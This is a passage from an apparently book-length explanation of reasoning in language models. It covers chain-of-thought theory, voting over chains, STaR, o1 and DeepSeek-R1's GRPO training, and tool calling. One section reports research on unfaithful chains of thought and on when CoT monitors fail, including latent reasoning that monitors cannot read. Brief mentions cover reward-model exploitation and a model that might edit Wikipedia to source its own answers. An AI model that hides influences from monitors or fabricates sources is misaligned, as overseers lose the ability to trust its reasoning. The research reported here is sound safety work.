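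The scratchpad model had much more training data, however. When both models trained on the same few hundred problems, the scratchpad version did worse, at 5.1%. After the researchers added 17,000 model-written programs, its score rose to 17.3%, while direct prediction fell to 5.1%. Writing out steps let the model learn from the extra data, but it needed enough examples to learn the format.

Nye and colleagues also suggested training models to use the scratchpad through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 later popularized a version of this idea.

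### Why steps help a network of fixed depth

A language model's layers run in order, each working on the output of the one before. Much of the computation within a layer happens in parallel. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can depend on one another in a single run. A calculation in which every step needs the previous result will exceed that limit if it is long enough, however wide the network is.

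Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this precise for transformers, the type of network that GPT-3 and its successors use. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are built from simple AND, OR and NOT gates. Their main result is that if a transformer with a fixed number of layers writes T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. T may grow as any polynomial in the input length, and the network's internal width has to grow only with the logarithm of that length.

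The proof uses one written token for each gate. To process a gate, the transformer looks up the gate's two input values, which are either in the question or among the tokens already written. It computes the gate's output and writes it as the next token. That token enters the first layer on the next run, so all the layers are available again for the following gate. A chain of 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out 1,000 operations in sequence.

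Without written steps, the same kind of network is much weaker. If it rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, it can't determine whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The coin test is the same problem, since the coin ends heads up exactly when the number of flips is even. The theory also explains why the dots failed. Every dot is the same token, so writing one passes no partial result back to the first layer.

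Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to combine a series of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one position out of five. Models that wrote out the result after each shuffle learned the task. The researchers also trained models with the partial results as extra targets, but without letting them write those results down and build on them. These models did much worse than the ones that wrote out their steps, so the gain can't come only from the extra information in training.

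The result shows only that suitable weights exist, and ordinary training may never find them. It also allows a different network for each input length. Still, the limit that chain of thought removes is severe. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no bound on its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

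### Asking for steps without examples

Wei and colleagues' method requires someone to write worked solutions. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", placed where the answer would begin. The model continues with its reasoning. A second prompt then contains the question, that reasoning, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completes.

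With an InstructGPT model, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight examples scored 33.8% and 15.6% when the examples lacked reasoning, and 93.0% and 48.7% when they included it.

The prompt works only if its wording encourages reasoning. On MultiArith, accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think", 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" Since one general sentence is enough, the model must already have been able to write useful steps, and the prompt only made it likely to do so. OpenAI had published few details of the training data, so it is harder to establish what in the training produced this ability.

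Writing out steps doesn't help with every kind of question. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On arithmetic, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then continued with unnecessary steps and ended with a wrong answer.

### Voting over several chains

A single mistake can spoil a chain, since later steps build on it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reduced this risk by having the model answer the same question many times. Random sampling makes the chains differ. Software then discards the reasoning and counts the final answers:

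chosen answer = the a that maximises Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

Here aᵢ is the answer at the end of chain i, and 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 when aᵢ = a and 0 otherwise.

One of their examples is a 60-mile bike trip on which Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question asks for the distance between the stops. When PaLM 540B always took the most likely token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer by different routes. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. The other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Suppose that three more chains give 40, 45 and 5. The votes are then:

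| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 |
| 45 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can work even if most chains are wrong, provided that the wrong answers scatter. For example, the right answer wins with two votes out of five if the other three chains all give different answers. Voting fails if the wrong answers cluster. If 30% of chains reach the right answer and 40% reach the same wrong one, more samples make the wrong result more certain.

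With 40 samples per question, PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. A GPT-3 model trained on code rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weak models gained less, with a 20-billion-parameter model rising only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The share of chains that agree correlates with accuracy, so it gives a rough measure of confidence.

Forty samples take about 40 times as much computation as one, but Wang and colleagues found that five or ten give most of the gain. The method also works only when software can compare the answers. Two essays or two large code changes will rarely match exactly, so simple voting is of limited use for much of the work people give to agents.

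Voting doesn't make any individual chain longer, so it can't replace a long series of dependent steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, which a transformer of fixed depth can't do directly for large networks under standard assumptions. According to the paper's full title, one long chain can be worth "exponentially many short ones".

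### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

A chain of thought looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. If the account is reliable, people or other software could read it to spot mistakes and bad intentions. This matters especially for agents, which reason before taking actions with real effects, as in the early agent method ReAct.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, information can also pass directly from the prompt to the answer, and the written steps may then justify a choice that the model has already made.

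Turpin and colleagues found evidence of such shortcuts in 2023. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how these experiments added a bias to the prompt, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the multiple-choice options. The bias changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning contained an argument for the answer and no sign that the bias had caused it.

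In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in the prompts of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains before they answer. The models frequently based an answer on a hint without mentioning it in the chain, although one might expect this training to make their answers depend more on the chain. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) groups these results with similar findings by Turpin and colleagues.

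In other tests, researchers cut the chain short, rephrase it, replace it with meaningless filler, or insert an error into it, then check whether the answer changes. If an inserted error doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't rely on that step. Reviews of these tests disagree about the effect of model size. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes larger models as generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that problems are worse in larger models. The second pattern would make sense on easy questions, because a more capable model can answer more of them without using its chain.

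### Reasoning that a task requires

Emmons and colleagues gave a partly reassuring reply in 2025. In the earlier experiments, the models could have answered without any chain of thought, so the text could have been a justification after the fact. If a task is too hard to do without written steps, the model has to put its working into the text, where a monitor, usually a second language model that looks for signs of misbehaviour, can read it. When Emmons and colleagues tested such tasks, monitoring worked almost perfectly.

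The argument follows from the theory of serial computation, but it doesn't show that the chain is complete. A model may need a chain to reach its answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. Bürger and colleagues tested this with tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's records. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain. Then they removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and compared 1,000 chains written with the fact to 1,000 without it.

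If p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if accuracy is 50% with the patient's sex and 40% without it, R is (50 − 40) / 50, or 20%. If the chains reveal the important influences, sex should appear as a reason in at least 20% of correct responses.

For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a record entry about a thyroxine query influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never used either as a reason. A judge model labelled the chains, and the researchers' manual checks agreed with at least 93% of its labels.

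Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model added the influence of sex only after working through the chain. They took chains written without the fact and inserted it at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have acted while the model was writing, by biasing the reasoning without appearing in it.

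Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when the behavior to be detected itself requires many consecutive steps. A monitor would then be more likely to catch a complicated plan to cheat than a slight bias in how a model weighs evidence. Their experiments don't establish this, since they used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, but results from an earlier benchmark, MonitorBench, are consistent with it. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitoring on that benchmark was less effective when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps before it.

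A monitor can also fail when the model does use the relevant information, or succeed without a faithful chain. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found both cases in open reasoning models. When the models analysed security vulnerabilities, measurements of their internal activity showed that information about the vulnerability influenced the output. Yet a monitor given both the reasoning and the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common category. In another test, where the prompt contained a hint from an authority, the monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, although seven methods of internal analysis couldn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

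Monitoring also depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. The theory requires a model to feed intermediate results back into its own input, but these results don't have to be words. Some newer designs use "latent" reasoning, in which the model passes itself lists of numbers between steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could still detect when such models relied on a hint. Monitors trained on text translations of the hidden steps succeeded on maths problems, where reliance on a hint tends to show up as a mismatch in the working. For general question answering, the translations did not make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

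## Training models to reason with checkable rewards

Chain-of-thought prompting draws on whatever reasoning ability a model already has. Training can strengthen that ability, but detailed worked solutions are expensive to write, and judging a long argument step by step is hard. Researchers avoided both problems by grading only the final answer. The model writes its own reasoning, software checks the answer, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. A reward computed by such a check is called a verifiable reward, and reasoning models learn from these rewards.

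### STaR

An early version of the idea came from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked solutions, and thousands of questions that had known answers but no solutions. Each round of training had four steps:

1. With the worked solutions in its prompt, the model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
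2. Software discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. Fine-tuning trains the original GPT-J on all the reasoning that reached a correct answer, with the hints removed.

The resulting model then generates the attempts for the next round. The hints let the model learn from questions it fails. Without them, it would learn only from its successes and stop improving once it couldn't solve any new questions.

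On the everyday-knowledge test CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked solutions in its prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 72.5% after training with STaR. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, GPT-J scored 3.1%, 5.8% and 10.7% in the same three setups. STaR's hints added nearly 4 points on CommonsenseQA and less than 1 on GSM8K.

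STaR looks like repeated fine-tuning, but it approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which to change the weights is then:

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its known answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ are the reasoning and answer that the model wrote. The factor 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is 0 for a wrong answer, so only successful attempts change the model, just as if the failures had been discarded.

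A correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and some bad reasoning gets into the training data. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly to collect more correct attempts, but this brought in more bad reasoning and produced worse models. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the start, and GPT-2 was too weak for this even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

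### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to make better use of its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong US high-school students in which every answer is a number, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of problems and o1 solved 74.4%, with one attempt per problem.

The announcement included two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy. Accuracy rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning in one graph, and with the computation o1 used while answering in the other. Both graphs show computation on a logarithmic scale, so a steady climb means that each doubling of computation adds roughly the same number of points, and each further point takes more computation than the last. OpenAI left the amounts of computation off the graphs and didn't describe the training algorithm.

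The second graph attracted attention because it showed a way to get better answers from a model without changing its weights. Game-playing programs already did this. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe earlier uses in poker and Go, where searching ahead during play helped AlphaGo Zero reach superhuman strength. Language models had mostly relied on voting among the answers from several chains of reasoning, but adding more chains soon stops helping. In the slides' example, voting raised the score of Google's Minerva on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, with the gains levelling off before 100 samples.

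According to OpenAI, o1 learned through training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and change approach when the current one wasn't working. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis, infers that this is search inside the chain of thought, with no separate search program. DeepSeek soon produced similar behaviour with a training method it published.

Sampling many answers still helped o1. Its AIME score rose to 83.3% with a vote over 64 samples, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose the answer from 1,000 samples. OpenAI gave a version of o1 further training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, which was above the gold-medal threshold. Evidently, the model could write many correct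 programs that it was unlikely to produce in a single try.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its own reasoning models in January 2025. That September, *Nature* published a revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Of the two main models, R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while R1 went through further stages that made it usable as a product.

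R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. In a short prompt, they asked the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its answer inside another, without advising it on how to reason.

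Each attempt could earn two rewards of equal weight:

- **Accuracy:** software compares the final answer with the known one or, for a programming problem, runs the code against a set of tests.
- **Format:** software checks that the reasoning is inside its markers.

The team avoided reward models for these tasks, because a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit a reward model's errors. According to the longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning data included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.

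### One GRPO update

The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each attempt against other attempts at the same question. It maximises:

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β D_KL ) ]

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)

G is the number of attempts in the group and rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. The advantage Aᵢ is how far that reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. The ratio ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. D_KL is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as in InstructGPT, and its weight β is only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point.

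Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice. If all eight attempts earn the format reward, it raises every score equally and has no effect on the advantages, so only accuracy matters:

```
rewards:              1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
mean:                 2 / 8 = 0.25
standard deviation:   √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433
correct attempts:     (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
incorrect attempts:   (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58
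```

The update makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six incorrect ones less likely. Each correct attempt gets three times as strong a push as each incorrect one, so the total upward and downward pushes are equal. With one success in eight, the correct attempt's advantage would be +2.65, so rare successes have a large effect. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the question has no effect on accuracy.

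All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the decisive step. Over many attempts this should partly even out, because such detours also appear in wrong solutions, while useful steps appear mainly in correct ones.

The clip works as it did in PPO, InstructGPT's algorithm. DeepSeek needed it because it generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 updates in a row, so by the last update the weights differed from those that had generated the attempts. Guo and colleagues set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which allows far more movement than InstructGPT's limit of about 20%. They found that a low ε cut off learning for many tokens and a high one could make training unstable.

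PPO also needs a separate value network, usually about as large as the language model. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. A value network has to predict the final result from a partial answer, which is especially hard when the model may later reverse what it has written. PPO's drift penalty can also discourage long answers. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's main advantages were therefore that it used fewer resources and was easier to run.

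### What changed during training

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and voting raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels reached its final value early.

Responses also grew longer, although neither reward depends on length. Longer reasoning was presumably more often correct, so training favoured it. The limit on response length also contributed. DeepSeek doubled it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

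The content of the reasoning also changed. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one solution the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. Word counts are a rough guide because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but the rise in accuracy suggests that at least some of the checking was useful.

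The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. That excludes the much larger job of training the base model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and its training had covered little besides problems with checkable answers. To build R1, DeepSeek started again from the same base model and trained it in four stages.

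In the first stage, the model learned from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most came from R1-Zero. The team kept solutions with correct answers, and people and another DeepSeek model rewrote them in a more conversational style. The second stage was reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance but made the text easier to follow.

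In the third stage, DeepSeek sampled many solutions from the new model, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of them, much as STaR had done. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. The fourth stage combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| After which stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
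|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| 1. Readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| 3. Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The readable examples improved instruction-following, but the model reasoned less well than R1-Zero until later stages restored that ability. Preference rewards came last, in only the final 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps. In a longer run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, which is the same over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) similarly explains that preference rewards become workable only once the model's reasoning is well established.

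### Computation spent while answering

A reasoning model can write more when a problem is harder. On problems from 2024 maths competitions, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A question like 1 + 1 took fewer than 100.

GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens on the same problems and solved 24.7%. Voting over 16 separate samples, which can't correct one another's errors, hardly improved its score, even though together they use more tokens than one R1 answer. On AIME, voting over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

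The two models differ in much more than the length of their answers, so DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base as R1, is a fairer comparison. It scored 39.2% on AIME, about half of R1's 79.8%. When reasoning at length, R1 sometimes wrote far more than an easy question needed, and sometimes continued with a wrong approach to the end. Voting over 64 samples still raised its AIME score to 86.7%.

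### New ability or more reliable sampling

It is disputed whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If n attempts at a problem include c correct ones, the estimate is:

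pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct attempts out of eight, as in the GRPO example, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

The researchers compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and used instruction-tuned starting models for code and images. The trained models won when k was small. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting models generally caught up and overtook them. In one experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on competition problems that it had not trained on:

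| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the chance of solving a problem at the first attempt, but it reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a Qwen base model solved 23 at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model also solved 19 of those.

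This result fits how GRPO works, because the algorithm can only reinforce solutions that the model happens to write. When every attempt at a problem fails, nothing pushes the model towards a solution, and reinforcing familiar solutions to other problems may make unusual approaches rarer. Yue and colleagues found that reduced randomness in the model's outputs explained only part of the narrowing.

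Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' maths scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that a base model solved, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Such checks can miss errors, because one AIME solution they print as a correct chain of thought gives 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905. The errors cancel out, so the final answer is right. Guessing is much less likely to explain the code results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

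The same solution shows that a base model can already check its work. When its first calculation gave a negative number of residents, the model wrote that this was impossible and started again. Yue and colleagues cite several other studies that trace such reflection to base models. DeepSeek's base model may have been helped by its web data, which included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test this, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't depend on earlier exposure to the output of reasoning models, although this test doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

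Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, presumably because those solutions included approaches that the smaller model rarely or never produced itself. DeepSeek also found that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME after learning from R1, against 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead.

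These results may not generalise to other tests or longer training. The narrowing wasn't universal, since all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the easier MATH500 test. Their controlled runs were also short, lasting at most 450 steps on 2,000 problems, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on far more data. Increasing the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32 helped a little at high k, but the base model still did better. The researchers left open whether much more training would change the result.

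*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position, and its full title adds "beyond the base model". A curriculum controls the order or difficulty of training problems. This could plausibly help because practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a hard one above zero, giving GRPO some correct answers to reinforce.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts, so the line between "can't" and "almost never does" depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that short training runs on small and medium-sized models mostly increase the likelihood of solutions the model could already produce. It doesn't establish a limit on what larger runs can achieve.

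### What reasoning models gave agents

Greater reliability is valuable to an agent even if it involves no new ability. An agent usually can't make 256 attempts at a step and keep the best, because it often can't recognise the best one and some actions can't be undone. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such tasks. Raising that rate to 98% increases the share it finishes to about 67%.

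Reasoning models also plan, check their work and backtrack without worked examples or a prompt to think step by step. R1 did worse with examples in its prompt, and DeepSeek recommends stating only the problem and the desired output format. In an agent, these behaviors can help the model detect when a result contradicts its plan and try something else.

R1 was only a partial step towards agents. It couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators, and it was weaker than other models at producing structured output. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 49.2%, not far above DeepSeek-V3's 42.0%. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

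### The need for a checkable answer

Maths and code suit this training because a program can often score an answer 1 or 0 without human judgment, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct, but software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

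Good checks can take a lot of work to build. Programming-contest sites don't publish their full tests, so for some of R1's data DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test cases. The team removed tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught faulty solutions, because weak tests would have rewarded programs that only appeared to work.

For short factual answers, another model can compare the response with a reference, and DeepSeek found this fairly robust. It works much less well for essays and other open-ended requests, which may have many good responses and no agreed standard. Consistent with this, human judges strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. For open-ended tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-checked examples and short runs with reward models, and it describes large-scale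 reinforcement learning without a reliable check as an open problem.

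## Function calling and the standards built on it

A reasoning model such as R1 still needs other software to look up a fact or run a program. In function calling, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs in a format that software can read. The software then runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model has to learn the format and when a tool is worth using. WebGPT learned both from people, while Toolformer learned mostly from its own predictions.

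### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and part of the current page. It then wrote one command from a short list, which included searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, quoting a passage and finishing. Software carried out the command and prepared the next summary. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model lost anything the summary left out. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted.

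GPT-3 couldn't use the browser at first because it hadn't been trained on the commands. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and fine-tuned the model to predict their commands. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them.

Reinforcement learning against this reward model helped only a little, with people preferring the resulting answers to the fine-tuned model's 58% of the time. Having the fine-tuned model produce 64 answers and using the reward model to pick one worked better, and people preferred the chosen answer 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that many attempts help partly because the web is unpredictable. More attempts let the model visit more sites, and the reward model evaluates what it found afterwards.

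Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The quoted passages let judges check an answer against its sources without researching the subject themselves. But judging this way also rewards sources that only look convincing. For example, WebGPT generated the answer that the power of thought can make wishes come true when asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed.

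The model could use the browser only to send searches and follow existing links, so Nakano and colleagues considered the risk of harmful side effects very low. But they warned that a model that could also fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model ever did it by chance.

### Toolformer

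Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted to avoid collecting thousands of demonstrations. They gave GPT-J, the model that STaR also used, a handful of examples for each of five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J then inserted possible calls into ordinary web text, and software ran them all. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following text easier to predict:

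L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed from j = i onwards

Here i is the position of the call, xⱼ is a token of the original text, and z is extra text placed in front of it. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. Without that second option, a call could score well just because its wording revealed the answer. The threshold τ varies by tool. The weights w sum to 1 and fall to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help predict the text immediately after it.

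In a web page that gave the length of the Nile, GPT-J inserted a question about the length just before the figure, and the tool returned 6,853 km. This lowered the loss by 2.08 (the call's score), so the next few tokens became about eight times as likely on average (e^2.08 ≈ 8). In a medical text about "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J inserted the pointless calculation 85 / 23, which scored −0.02. The filter was imperfect. A search prompted by the phrase "fast train to success" returned details of a 1971 pop single but still scored 0.92.

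Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in place. When the finished model wrote a call, software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. In the results below, "tools off" is the same trained model without the ability to make calls:

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9% | 34.9% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
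| ASDiv (maths problems) | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| MAWPS (maths problems) | 9.9% | 15.0% | 44.0% | 19.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 43.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

A calculator evidently helped more on these maths problems than GPT-3's far greater size. GPT-3 did much better than Toolformer on trivia, where Toolformer mostly used a Wikipedia search that often returned irrelevant text. Toolformer couldn't try a better query because the researchers allowed only one call per question. It also had no examples of using one tool's output as another's input.

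Toolformer was worse at choosing when to call a tool than these scores suggest. When it always picked the most likely next token, it made a call on only 8.5% of WebQuestions questions. The researchers therefore had software start a call whenever the token that opens a call was among the ten most likely. This raised the share of questions with a call to 100% and accuracy from 19.3% to 26.3%.

### One function call, step by step

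Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella in Boston. The developer of the chat program has declared a weather tool in JSON, a text format for named values:

```
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
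    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

This declaration is a schema that requires a city, written as text, and allows a unit, which must be one of two words. Software puts the schema into the context window along with the user's question. The model has no other information about the tool, so a vague description can easily lead to wrong calls.

The model then writes a request and stops:

```
{"name": "get_weather",
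 "arguments": {"city": "Boston", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

At this point nothing has happened except that some more text exists. The software around the model reads the request, checks it against the schema and contacts a weather service. The model isn't running in the meantime. When the service replies, the software adds the result to the context:

```
{"temperature": 11, "conditions": "rain"}
```

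It runs the model again, and this time the model writes an ordinary sentence telling the user to take an umbrella.

As Lambert explains, the model only emits tokens and never connects to anything itself. The software that handles its requests can refuse one or show it to the user first. It also reports failures, so if the weather service doesn't recognise the city, the model receives the error message as the result and can correct the name and try again. If the model doesn't stop after its request, it may make up the weather, because a plausible result is a likely continuation of the text.

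### OpenAI's 2023 release

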